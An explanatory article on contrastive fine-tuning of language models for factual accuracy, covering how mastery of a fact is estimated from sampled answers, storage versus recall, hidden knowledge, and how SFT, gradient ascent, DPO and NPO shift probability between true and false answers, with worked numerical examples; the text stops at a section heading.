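# Contrastive fine-tuning from a language model's own knowledge: reinforcing, suppressing and correcting facts

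## How language models hold facts and how fine-tuning changes them

Fine-tuning is further training of a language model that has already learned from a large body of text. Contrastive fine-tuning makes some answers to a question more likely and others less likely. When the goal is factual accuracy, many of the answers come from the model itself. Researchers ask it the same question many times, mark each answer right or wrong, and train it on the marked answers. They hope this reduces the number of false answers. That would not necessarily mean more true answers, because the model can also avoid an error by giving no answer.

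### From scores to answers

A language model is a neural network that takes text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. It first computes a raw score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum, so that the probabilities add up to one. For example, the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses a toy vocabulary of four words with logits 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, which softmax turns into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

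To write an answer, a program draws one word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. If "Charles" has a probability of 0.9 and "Darwin" has a probability of 0.95 after it, the answer "Charles Darwin" has a probability of about 0.86. The same question can therefore get different answers, and a setting called temperature controls how much they vary. The program divides the logits by the temperature before applying softmax. In the textbook's example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the top word's probability from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95. As the temperature approaches zero, the program always picks the most likely word, which is called greedy decoding. An answer can therefore have a fairly high probability and still never appear under greedy decoding.

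### Facts in the parameters

What the model knows about Darwin is stored in its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine the logits, and not in a list of facts that this procedure consults. The model learned it from training text. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) shows this dependence on training text by comparing two versions of a LLaMA model with 3 billion parameters. On LAMA, a test of simple facts, the model reached 40.3% accuracy after training on ordinary text and 3.8% after training on anonymized text.

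Closed-book question answering tests a model with the question alone, without a document that contains the answer. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) named the task after closed-book exams. Their models' scores on trivia questions rose with size, from 29.1% at 220 million parameters to 50.1% at about 11 billion. They also pointed out that training doesn't guarantee a model will learn a particular fact, and that nobody can directly update or remove a fact stored in its parameters.

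According to *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026), a language model relies on different parameters for the same fact when the task changes. Fine-tuning a model on "A is B" also does not teach it "B is A". *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites this result among several signs that stored facts generalize poorly. Anyone who corrects a fact by training on one phrasing of a question has to check the other phrasings too.

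A model can also answer wrongly about a fact it holds. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) separated storage (the fact is somewhere in the parameters) from recall (the model produces it when asked). They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They tested storage by giving the model the article's text up to the answer, and recall by asking ordinary questions in different wordings and in both directions. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without step-by-step reasoning they could not recall 25–33% of them. Developers are likely to include Wikipedia in training data, so the storage figure is probably higher than it would be for more obscure material. The gap is still encouraging for fine-tuning, since a stored fact only needs to become easier to recall.

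### Confident false answers

"Hallucination" has many meanings in this literature. Here it means a specific, plausible but false answer given without any sign of doubt. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

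Their explanation is partly statistical. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work one out from others. The analysis derives a lower bound on the error rate from this: if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a freshly pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday questions. The other part of the explanation is that most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know". A blind guess at a birthday scores 1/365 of a point on average, which is still more than zero, so developers who optimize for such tests favour models that guess.

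### The question sets

Most of the experiments draw on the same few collections of questions. *TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) contains about 95,000 questions with answers from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites, such as "What is solid CO2 commonly called?" *Natural Questions* (Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, 2019) uses real, anonymized Google queries, for which annotators marked the answer, if there was one, on a Wikipedia page. Its training set has 307,373 examples. Both collections come with documents for models to read, which closed-book tests leave out.

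EntityQuestions and PopQA are more uniform, because both draw their questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts in the form subject, relation, object. *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers* (Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) introduced EntityQuestions, which uses a template for each of 24 relations to produce questions like "Where was Arve Furset born?" *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) introduced PopQA, which has about 14,000 questions on 16 relations and records the monthly views of each subject's Wikipedia page. Questions about obscure subjects were hard for models of any size. On the 4,000 least popular questions, a model with 6 billion parameters scored about 15%, and the far larger GPT-3 scored 19%. A correct answer on PopQA doesn't always mean that the model has stored the fact, because some answers can be guessed from the question. For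 example, a person's name often suggests their nationality.

Each question comes with a gold answer, the one the dataset records as correct. A program usually decides whether the model's answer matches it, but this matching makes mistakes. When Roberts and colleagues read 150 answers to Natural Questions that the program had marked wrong, only 62% were actually wrong. The others included answers that differed from the gold answer only in phrasing and correct answers that the annotators had not listed. These mistakes add noise to test results, but they do more harm in contrastive training, where the model is trained against correct answers that were marked wrong.

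### What ordinary fine-tuning leaves open

Training changes a language model's parameters in small steps to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next word. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next word, so it is 1.20 at a probability of 0.3 and 0.69 at 0.5.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies this loss to question and answer pairs, usually counting only the words of the answer. Continued pretraining (CPT) applies it to ordinary text, as if extending the original training data, and researchers use it to store new facts in a model. For example, to teach a model that Punta Gorda is the capital of Toledo District in Belize, SFT could use the question "What is the capital of Toledo District?" and score the model on the two words of the answer, "Punta" and "Gorda". CPT could use the sentence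 "Punta Gorda is the capital of Toledo District" and score the model on every word after the first, seven in all.

SFT seems better at drawing out facts a model already holds than at adding new ones. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2 on mixtures of facts it already held and facts it did not. The model learned the new facts much more slowly, and the more of them it learned, the worse it did on other questions.

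Their data also contain the Toledo question, which PaLM 2 sometimes answered with Punta Gorda and sometimes with Belmopan, the capital of Belize. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives Punta Gorda a probability of 0.3, Belmopan 0.6 and "I don't know" 0.1, and treat each answer as a single word. SFT on the correct answer raises Punta Gorda to 0.5. The remaining 0.5 could be split as 0.45 for Belmopan and 0.05 for "I don't know", or as 0.1 and 0.4. The cross-entropy loss is 0.69 in both cases, but users would notice the difference because the first model gives the false answer more than four times as often as the second.

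So SFT trains the model to give the target answer without specifying which answers to avoid. *ORPO* (Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024) says that SFT has no penalty on unwanted answers. This is slightly too strong, because probabilities sum to one, so making Punta Gorda more likely must make something else less likely. But that need not be the unwanted answer. When Hong and colleagues fine-tuned a small model only on the preferred replies in a set of dialogues, the rejected replies also became more likely. Two replies to the same message share much of their style and wording, so the effect may be weaker for short factual answers.

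### Adding what not to say

Contrastive training uses both positive and negative examples. A positive example is an answer that training makes more likely, or moves closer to the target answer inside the model, where the network represents text as lists of numbers. A negative example is an answer that training makes less likely, or moves further from the target. For the Toledo question, Punta Gorda is the natural positive and Belmopan the natural negative. "I don't know" can be either, depending on mastery, which is the share of the model's sampled answers that are correct. If the model nearly always gets the capital right, a refusal is a fault and should be a negative. If it never does, a refusal is the best answer available to it and should be the positive.

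The crudest way to use a negative example is to reverse the SFT update, changing the parameters to lower the answer's probability. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) does this for part of its loss. More refined losses, such as direct preference optimization (DPO) and negative preference optimization (NPO), measure each change in probability relative to a frozen copy of the original model.

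The usual measure of how far fine-tuning has moved a model from the original is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the sum, over all possible answers, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one, weighted by the new probability: KL = Σ p_new · log(p_new / p_old). It is zero when nothing has changed. In the Toledo example, the KL divergence from the original model is 0.09 for the outcome that leaves Belmopan's probability at 0.45, and 0.63 for the one that cuts it to 0.1. Many training methods add the KL divergence to the loss as a penalty, to protect everything else the model can do. The penalty also resists the change that a negative example is meant to produce, so its weight must be chosen carefully.

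An experiment in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (Hamdan and Yuret, 2025) shows most clearly how much negative examples can add. On ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren, SFT of one copy of Mistral-7B on 6,615 correct answers raised accuracy from 60% to 66%, but the most likely wrong answers lost little of their probability. Hamdan and Yuret then trained a second copy on wrong answers only. Scoring each option by its log-probability under the first copy minus that under the second raised accuracy to 81%. Most of the gain came within a few hundred wrong answers, far too few to teach the model the science, so it must already have had the knowledge.

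Plausible wrong answers worked best, and *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) argues the same for reasoning tasks. But using sentences from an unrelated test as the wrong answers still brought the score to 70%. Some of the gain may have nothing to do with facts, because subtracting the second copy's score also removes the effect of how likely an option is as a piece of English. The two-copy model picks from a list and cannot easily write its own answers, so the experiment does not show whether using wrong answers helps as much when a model has to do so.

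### Four aims

In *Refine Knowledge of Large Language Models via Adaptive Contrastive Learning*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) want such training to make a model consolidate correct knowledge, deepen partial knowledge, forget false knowledge and acknowledge what it doesn't know. Consolidating and deepening can count as one aim, because both strengthen a true answer that the model already gives at least some of the time. Forgetting is worth separating from correcting, because suppressing a false answer does not teach the model the true one.

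The Toledo question calls for consolidating because the model already answers "Punta Gorda" on some runs. Training should make it give that answer on nearly all of them.

Gekhman and colleagues tested PaLM 2 on what kind of work Scott McGrew does. Under greedy decoding, the model answered "film director" and "actor". It gave the correct answer, "journalist", only occasionally, and only when they sampled at a higher temperature. Training against "film director" alone will make that answer less common, but the probability it loses may well shift to "actor", which is also false.

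To correct the error, training contrasts "journalist" with "film director", which specifies which answer should gain probability. This requires a reliable gold answer. Correction is also much harder when the model never produces the right answer, because training then has to store a new fact as well as remove an old error. For example, when asked where Benedict is located, PaLM 2 gave answers that included Louisiana and New Mexico, but never the correct one, Hubbard County.

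Training a model to admit ignorance suits questions like Kalai's birthday, where the three dates serve as negatives and "I don't know" as the positive. A model that answers 40 of 100 questions correctly and 60 wrongly, then learns to refuse 30 of those 60, halves its errors and keeps its 40 correct answers. If refusal spreads to five questions that it used to get right, its correct answers fall to 35.

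## When a model counts as knowing a fact

The choice of positive and negative examples depends on mastery. If c of n sampled answers to a question are correct, the estimate of mastery is c/n. This estimates the probability that the model answers correctly when asked this question in this wording at this temperature. Temperature alone can change that probability substantially. In the invented Toledo example, the correct answer, Punta Gorda, had a probability of 0.3, Belmopan 0.6 and "I don't know" 0.1. Mastery is 0.3 at a temperature of 1, about 0.2 at a temperature of 0.5, and zero under greedy decoding.

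### How noisy ten samples are

Researchers often take about ten samples per question, which requires little compute but gives an imprecise score. The number of correct answers follows the binomial distribution, so with true mastery p, the probability of exactly k correct answers out of n is C(n,k) · p^k · (1−p)^(n−k), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Suppose that p is 0.6 and that a study counts a question as known if it scores 0.7 or more. The probabilities of 7, 8, 9 and 10 correct answers are 0.215, 0.121, 0.040 and 0.006, which add up to 0.38, so the study would wrongly count the question as known about 38% of the time. A hundred samples would reduce this to about 2.5% but take ten times as much compute.

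A stricter cut-off shifts the errors to questions with higher mastery. *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) counted a question as known only if all ten answers were correct. A question with mastery 0.6 almost never passes this test, but even one with mastery 0.9 fails it 65% of the time. A question with mastery 0.1 produces no correct answer in ten samples 35% of the time, and in those cases it can't be distinguished from a question the model cannot answer at all.

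Noise also distorts comparisons of scores from before and after training. If researchers select questions with low scores, some will have scored low by chance, and those scores will tend to rise when researchers sample the model again, even without training. A fair comparison needs fresh samples from the untrained model.

Averages over many questions are much steadier than estimates for single questions. When Calderon and colleagues resampled their data, eight answers per question were enough to estimate the share of questions above a cut-off of 0.5 to within half a percentage point. But contrastive training picks its examples one question at a time, so noise in the single-question estimates still affects which examples are picked.

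### The SLiCK classes

Gekhman and colleagues took far more samples to sort the questions for their PaLM 2 experiments, using a scheme called SLiCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge). Their version of PaLM 2 had not been trained to follow instructions, so they used few-shot prompting, showing it four solved questions of the same type before each real one. For instance, one prompt gave the occupations of Nicolas Roeg and three other people before asking for Ron Konopka's.

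They drew ten such sets of solved questions at random. For each set, the model gave one greedy answer and 16 answers sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which makes 10 greedy and 160 sampled answers per question. Greedy decoding involves no chance, so the greedy answers could differ only because the solved questions differed. The answers determine the class:

| Class | 10 greedy answers | 160 sampled answers | Share of 81,700 training questions | Example |
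|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All correct | Any result | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? |
| MaybeKnown | Some correct, but not all | Any result | 25% | What is the capital of Toledo District? |
| WeaklyKnown | None correct | At least one correct | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? |
| Unknown | None correct | None correct | 34% | Where is Benedict located? |

The shares vary widely by type of question. For PaLM 2, 61% of the questions about capitals are HighlyKnown, compared with 3% of those about musicians' record labels.

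The classes are defined first by greedy answers, so they do not always reflect how well the model knows a fact. Suppose the possible answers are all single words, and under every prompt the right one has a probability of 0.4 and two wrong ones have 0.3 each. The question is HighlyKnown, although only 47% of answers sampled at a temperature of 0.5 would be right. If the right answer instead has a probability of 0.45 and a single wrong one has 0.55, the question is WeaklyKnown, with 40% of sampled answers right. WeaklyKnown also includes questions with as few as one correct answer in 160.

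Gekhman and colleagues tested the Unknown class and found it reliable. After fine-tuning on other questions, PaLM 2 answered at most 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly. They compared this with P(True), a measure that needs less computation. P(True) is the probability the model gives to "True" when asked whether a proposed answer is true. When they used low P(True) scores to label the same number of questions as unknown, the fine-tuned model could answer more of them. The Unknown class also contained more answerable questions when they used fewer than ten prompts. This reliability required more than 15 million model answers.

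Later studies have kept the class names but changed the settings. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) uses 20 prompts per question, each with three solved questions. A question that a model gets right under 90% of prompts has a 35% chance of being classed as HighlyKnown with ten prompts and a 12% chance with twenty. The HighlyKnown label therefore doesn't mean quite the same thing in different papers.

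### Knowing what it knows

A model may be able to answer a question and still refuse, or be unable to answer and do so anyway. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023) arranged these possibilities in a two-by-two grid, and Cheng and colleagues adapted it to refusals:

| | The model has the knowledge | The model lacks the knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| **It answers** | Known known: a correct answer | Unknown unknown: a false answer |
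| **It refuses** | Unknown known: a needless refusal | Known unknown: a justified refusal |

In each name, the second word is about whether the model has the knowledge, and the first about whether its behaviour fits that.

Refusals are a crude guide to what a model can detect about its own knowledge. Cheng and colleagues searched the answers of Llama-2-7b-chat for phrases such as "I don't know" and "not sure" and found very few, so nearly all its errors count as unknown unknowns. The model may have been unable to recognize the questions it would get wrong, or its training may not have taught it to refuse.

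*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) separates the two with two prompts. The first is the question itself. The second is a question about whether the model knows the answer, with instructions to reply "Yes" only if it is sure and "No" otherwise. Comparing the replies shows how well the model's reports about its knowledge match its answers, even if it never declines a question unprompted. A model that always replies "Yes" to the second prompt would still look overconfident, though the reasons might have little to do with its knowledge.

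Papers also use the same cell names for different things. Li and colleagues, who use two cut-offs on mastery, call a question an unknown known if the model answers it correctly only some of the time. Cheng and colleagues use the term for a question that the model could answer but refuses. Training needs to make answers more reliable in the first case and reduce refusals in the second, so the two cases need different negative examples.

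### Storage and recall

Low mastery can come from a failure of storage or a failure of recall, which the tests by Calderon and colleagues separate.

One of their facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again. In the two storage tests, a model saw the Wikipedia passage up to Paterson's name and had to either continue the text or answer a question about the bassist. The four recall questions came without the passage. The answer to two of them was the bassist, and the answer to the other two was the band. The researchers sampled eight answers to each question and had another model grade them. The tested model passed a question if more than half of its gradable answers were correct. A fact counted as stored if the model passed at least one of the two storage tests, and as known only if it passed all four recall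 questions.

They ran the recall questions both with and without "thinking", in which the model writes intermediate text before answering. The table shows the results for 5 of the 13 models, as percentages of facts. The rows add up to slightly less than 100 because up to 1% of facts failed the storage tests but became known with thinking.

| Model | Stored, recalled directly | Stored, recalled only with thinking | Stored, not recalled | Not stored |
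|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 6.8 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 23.1 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | 23.6 | 7.4 | 32.8 | 35.3 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 10.4 | 3.6 | 28.9 | 56.7 |

GPT-5.2 thus could not directly recall 35.5% of the facts, although it had stored them. Even with thinking, it failed on 24.4% of all facts, and 72% of those errors were recall failures. This share is lower for small models, which researchers fine-tune most often. It was about half for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model and about a third for the 4-billion-parameter one. Better recall would therefore fix most of GPT-5.2's errors on these facts, but not most of those made by the smallest model in the table.

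Some of the gap between storage and recall comes from the definitions, because a fact counts as stored if it passes one of two tests, but as known only if it passes all four. A fact with a mastery of 0.6 on every test would pass each one, by getting at least five of eight answers right, 59% of the time. If the tests are independent, it would count as stored 84% of the time and as known only 12% of the time. But the definitions cannot explain all of the gap, because GPT-5 still failed to recall 17% of the facts it had stored when only the two questions in the same direction as the article counted.

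The failures were more common for facts from less-viewed pages and for questions that reversed the direction of the article. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth, but it directly recalled 84.6% of the stored facts in the first group and 63.3% in the second. GPT-5 recalled 83% of stored facts when asked in the original direction and 74% when asked in reverse. When the researchers offered four possible answers, however, the reversed questions were no harder for most models, so the models could pick out answers that they could not produce.

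Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest. In the GPT-5 and Gemini models, which were specially trained to think, it recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, compared with less than 20% of the facts they had not stored. It also made correct answers more consistent across the eight samples, so it did more than make the guesses more varied. In the Gemma 3 models, by contrast, step-by-step prompting raised the chance of at least one correct answer but made the models less consistent.

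### Hidden knowledge

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for stored facts in the internal workings of three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each question, they gave every answer a score computed from the model and paired every right answer with every wrong one. They defined K, their measure of knowledge, as the share of pairs in which the right answer scored higher.

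One of their examples asks which company produces the Volvo B58. Volvo Buses makes this bus, but BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. Gemma 2 gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01. Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The model gave the right answer the higher probability in only three of them, so K was 0.375.

The researchers then scored the answers with a probe, a simple classifier they had trained on other questions. It estimates whether an answer is correct from the numbers inside the network after the network has processed the question and the answer. The probe ranked all eight pairs correctly, so K was 1. The researchers say a model has hidden knowledge when a score based on its internal numbers does better than every score based on its output probabilities, including P(True).

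The test used about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels, with 1,000 sampled answers to each. The probe's K was on average 40% higher than that of the best output-based score. The difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the gold answer above every wrong answer even though the model never produced the gold answer in 1,000 attempts.

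This is good evidence that sampling misses some stored facts, though the exact figure is less certain. The probe's positive training examples were greedy answers identical to the gold answer, while its negatives were sampled at a high temperature, so the probe may have partly learned to prefer neatly written names. Ranking an answer first is also easier than producing it, as in the multiple-choice tests by Calderon and colleagues.

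### What a model's own answers can teach it

If a model gives the right answer in three of ten samples, those three answers can serve as positive examples, and training on them can make the right answer more common. If the model holds the fact but never produces it, sampling yields no positive examples, so the researcher has to supply the gold answer. Training on that answer may then draw out knowledge the model already has. If the parameters never held the fact, sampling yields only false answers and perhaps refusals. The false answers can serve as negative examples, but the fact itself has to come from outside the model.

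More sampling does little to solve this problem. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues found no correct answer among 1,000 samples for 56% of the questions. Greedy decoding was right 21.2% of the time on average, and letting the probe choose the best of the 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%. Adding the gold answer to the choices wherever it was missing raised accuracy to 32.0%, so much of the possible improvement lay in answers that the models could recognize but did not generate.

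Kaplan and colleagues suggest that some facts a model seems to lose during fine-tuning may still be in its parameters, with only recall damaged. A fall in mastery cannot show whether the model has lost a fact or only become worse at recalling it.

### Hard cases

A lucky guess counts toward mastery as much as a remembered fact. Suppose a model has no information about a person and picks one of ten occupations at random each time it is asked. It has a 65% chance of being right at least once in ten samples. It would almost certainly be right at least once in the 160 samples that SLiCK uses, so SLiCK would classify the question as WeaklyKnown. Training on that correct guess would teach the model something new, but the information would come from the gold answer used to mark the guess. *Inside-Out* reduces the problem by using questions that are hard to guess, such as who a person is married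 to. That question has billions of possible answers, compared with about 200 for a national capital. When questions are easier to guess, researchers can check how often the model gives the same answer about other subjects.

A model has a mastery of zero on a fact whether it repeats one falsehood ten times out of ten or gives ten different wrong answers. The two cases need different training. Gemma's preference for BMW gives training one obvious negative example, whereas the scattered birthdays in the example by Kalai and colleagues offer many weak ones. Some methods treat agreement between samples as a sign of knowledge, so they would misclassify the repeated falsehood as a known fact. Recording the share of the most common wrong answer alongside mastery would help separate the two cases. An answer can also appear false because of a fault in the dataset. Calderon and colleagues inspected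 237 facts for which their four strongest models had all failed at least one question, and discarded 43 because the questions were poor.

Automatic matching against the gold answer can make a fact the model knows look entirely unknown. For the Volvo B58, Gemma sometimes answered "Volvo" but never "Volvo Buses", so a program that requires an exact match would find no correct answers. In *Inside-Out*, this kind of matching recognized only 19–40% of the correct answers, depending on the type of question. The earlier SLiCK study reported a milder problem, with 90 of 100 answers that failed to match exactly being wrong. The two results are compatible because wrong answers in *Inside-Out* outnumbered right ones by about 60 to 1, so a program could be right about most of the answers it rejected and still miss most of the correct ones. Matching errors do more harm to contrastive training if the model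 repeats the same wording in every sample.

A model may answer a question about a fact correctly in only one wording, so mastery is a property of the question rather than of the stored fact. In 104 statistical comparisons, Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference between questions worded like the article and more natural ones. Those tests compared results across all the facts, so changes in opposite directions on individual facts could still have cancelled out. In the SLiCK data, changing only the solved examples in the prompt switched the greedy answer between right and wrong for the 25% of questions in MaybeKnown. Averaging over several wordings, with at least one kept out of training, gives a sounder estimate of whether the model knows a fact.

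## How a contrastive loss moves probability between answers

The loss function determines how training uses the positive and negative examples. Some losses compare the vectors, or lists of numbers, that represent text inside the network. Others compare the probabilities the model assigns to whole answers, which is more direct because those probabilities determine what the model writes.

### Contrast inside the network

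Cosine similarity, s(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), is the usual measure of how close two vectors are. Here u·v is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

The InfoNCE loss starts from one vector, the anchor a, which might represent a question. It compares the anchor with one positive vector p and several negative vectors n₁, n₂ and so on:

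L = −log [ e^(s(a,p)/τ) / (e^(s(a,p)/τ) + Σⱼ e^(s(a,nⱼ)/τ)) ]

This loss is cross-entropy with similarities in place of logits and the positive example in place of the correct word. Training reduces the loss by drawing the anchor towards the positive example and away from the negative ones. Li, Huang and colleagues use a loss of this type in their adaptive method.

The temperature τ controls how much the closest negatives count relative to the others. Suppose the anchor has a similarity of 0.6 with one negative and 0.1 with another. The closer negative accounts for 62% of the push away from negatives at a temperature of 1, and 99% at a temperature of 0.1.

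*Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (Tang and Khanna, 2026) tested a variant for unlearning, which means making a model forget chosen texts. The loss compares one positive with one negative at a time: L = −2τ · log σ((s(a,p) − s(a,n))/τ), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The anchor a was a text to forget, the positive p was a paraphrase of it, and the negatives n were 32 texts to keep. A small training step is guaranteed to make the anchor less similar to a negative only when there is just one, but with several, the anchor still moved away from their weighted average in 94% of 17,728 updates. Adding the loss improved five existing unlearning methods on every benchmark tested.

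But they always combined it with a loss on the model's output. Moving vectors apart does not by itself specify which answer the model should give.

### Contrast between whole answers

In the formulas below, p(y) is the probability that the model now gives to answer y, p_ref(y) is the probability under the frozen reference model, and y⁺ and y⁻ are the positive and negative answers.

Gradient ascent is the reversed SFT update. It uses only negatives and minimizes

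L_GA = log p(y⁻)

This quantity has no lower limit, so training keeps pushing it down even when the answer's probability is almost zero. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the result catastrophic collapse. When they trained a model to forget some of the 200 fictitious authors in the TOFU benchmark, its performance on everything else soon fell to zero. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a small Llama model trained this way answered a question about an author's parents by repeating the word "always".

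Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, uses pairs:

L_DPO = −log σ(βΔ), where Δ = log(p(y⁺)/p_ref(y⁺)) − log(p(y⁻)/p_ref(y⁻))

The margin Δ measures how much the positive answer has gained relative to the negative answer since training began. It starts at zero for every pair, whichever answer the model favours, so the loss starts at log 2, or about 0.69.

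The DPO loss comes from the problem of maximizing a reward r(y) minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. The best solution gives each answer the probability p(y) = p_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Rearranging gives r(y) = β log(p(y)/p_ref(y)) + β log Z. In the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of preferences, people prefer y⁺ to y⁻ with probability σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)). Substituting the expression for r cancels Z, and the negative log of the resulting probability is the DPO loss.

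So β sets the penalty for moving away from the reference model. It also determines when the push on each pair weakens. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) gives the strength of that push as β · σ(−βΔ). With β = 1, the push falls to half its initial strength once the ratio of p(y⁺) to p(y⁻) has tripled. With β = 0.1, the ratio has to grow about 59,000-fold.

DPO controls only the ratio of the correct answer's probability to the wrong answer's. In the Toledo example, the correct answer, Punta Gorda, starts with a probability of 0.30 and the wrong answer, Belmopan, with 0.60. With β = 1, the loss falls to 0.18 if Punta Gorda rises to 0.60 and Belmopan falls to 0.24. It also falls to 0.18 if Punta Gorda drops to 0.15 and Belmopan to 0.06, which leaves a probability of 0.79 for other answers.

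Negative preference optimization (NPO), from Zhang and colleagues, drops the positive from DPO:

L_NPO = (2/β) · log(1 + (p(y⁻)/p_ref(y⁻))^β)

An NPO step is a gradient ascent step multiplied by the weight W = 2p(y⁻)^β / (p(y⁻)^β + p_ref(y⁻)^β). The weight starts at 1 and shrinks towards zero as the answer becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. If β is close to zero, the weight stays close to 1 and NPO behaves like gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues proved that, for a simple classifier, the distance from the original model grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO.

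The reference model also has drawbacks. *Simplicity Prevails* argues that it makes NPO divide training effort unevenly between easy and hard examples, and that the weights have little effect early in training. W starts at 1 for every example, however likely the answer is, so the weights initially treat all examples the same.

### One step on three answers

Suppose the model has only three possible answers to the Toledo question, each a single word with its own logit, which training can move directly. Belize City, which is also wrong, has the remaining probability of 0.10.

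| Training step | Belmopan (false) | Punta Gorda (true) | Belize City (false) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Gradient ascent on Belize City | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Gradient ascent on Belmopan | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| DPO, Punta Gorda over Belize City | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.05 |
| DPO, Punta Gorda over Belmopan | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| SFT on Punta Gorda | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.09 |

A gradient ascent step of size 1 lowers the negative's logit by one minus its probability and raises every other answer's logit by that answer's probability. Belize City's logit therefore falls by 0.9, while Belmopan's rises by 0.6 and Punta Gorda's by 0.3. Because Belmopan, the most likely answer, gets the largest increase, the correct answer, Punta Gorda, becomes less likely even though training only targeted a false one. After three such steps, Belmopan has a probability of 0.89 and Punta Gorda 0.11.

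The same step applied to Belmopan lowers its logit by 0.4, and raises the correct answer's logit by 0.3 and the third answer's by 0.1. The correct answer is then about as probable as Belmopan, and a second step would raise its probability to 0.64.

NPO's first step is the same as gradient ascent's. On Belize City, the weight then falls to 0.42 if β is 1, but only to 0.93 if β is 0.1. NPO therefore slows the damage from a badly chosen negative but does not reverse it.

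*Style-Debiased DPO* (Yamamoto and Kawahara, 2026) shows that DPO moves only the two logits in the pair, by β/2 each at the first step. With β = 1, that step raises the logit of the true answer, Punta Gorda, by 0.5 and lowers the negative's by 0.5. This is enough to make Punta Gorda the most probable answer if the negative is Belmopan. If the negative is Belize City, Belmopan remains the most probable until a second step puts Punta Gorda ahead, by 0.50 to 0.46. In this example, a poor negative therefore slows DPO down but does not make the true answer less likely.

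The useful negative is therefore the false answer to which the model gives the most probability. *PretrainRL* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) searches for the most probable false answers and uses them as negatives. For gradient ascent and NPO, it also matters which answer is second most probable, because that answer gains the most probability when training suppresses the most probable one.

SFT does best in the table. It raises the correct answer's logit by 0.7 and lowers Belmopan's by 0.6 and Belize City's by 0.1, so most of the decrease already falls on Belmopan, the wrong answer the model favours. A DPO step of the same overall size against Belmopan would do almost exactly as well. If logits moved independently, there would be little reason to add negatives when the correct answer is available.

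### Shared words and shared parameters

In a real network, the same parameters produce all the logits, so the logits do not move independently. Training on one answer also changes the probability of similar answers, which is why SFT made the rejected replies more likely in the experiment by Hong and colleagues. In a similar experiment in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) found that this rise was slight and temporary, and that rewordings of the preferred replies followed the same pattern. A negative example can counteract such a change, but training on it also changes the probability of other answers.

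Most answers also consist of several words. For the Volvo B58, suppose the positive is "Volvo Buses" and the negative is "Volvo Trucks". Both begin with "Volvo", so that word's probability cancels out of the DPO loss, which then compares only the second words. Gemma 2 rarely gave "Volvo" because it favoured "BMW". This pair would not directly help correct that error, but using "BMW" as the negative would.

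### Likelihood displacement

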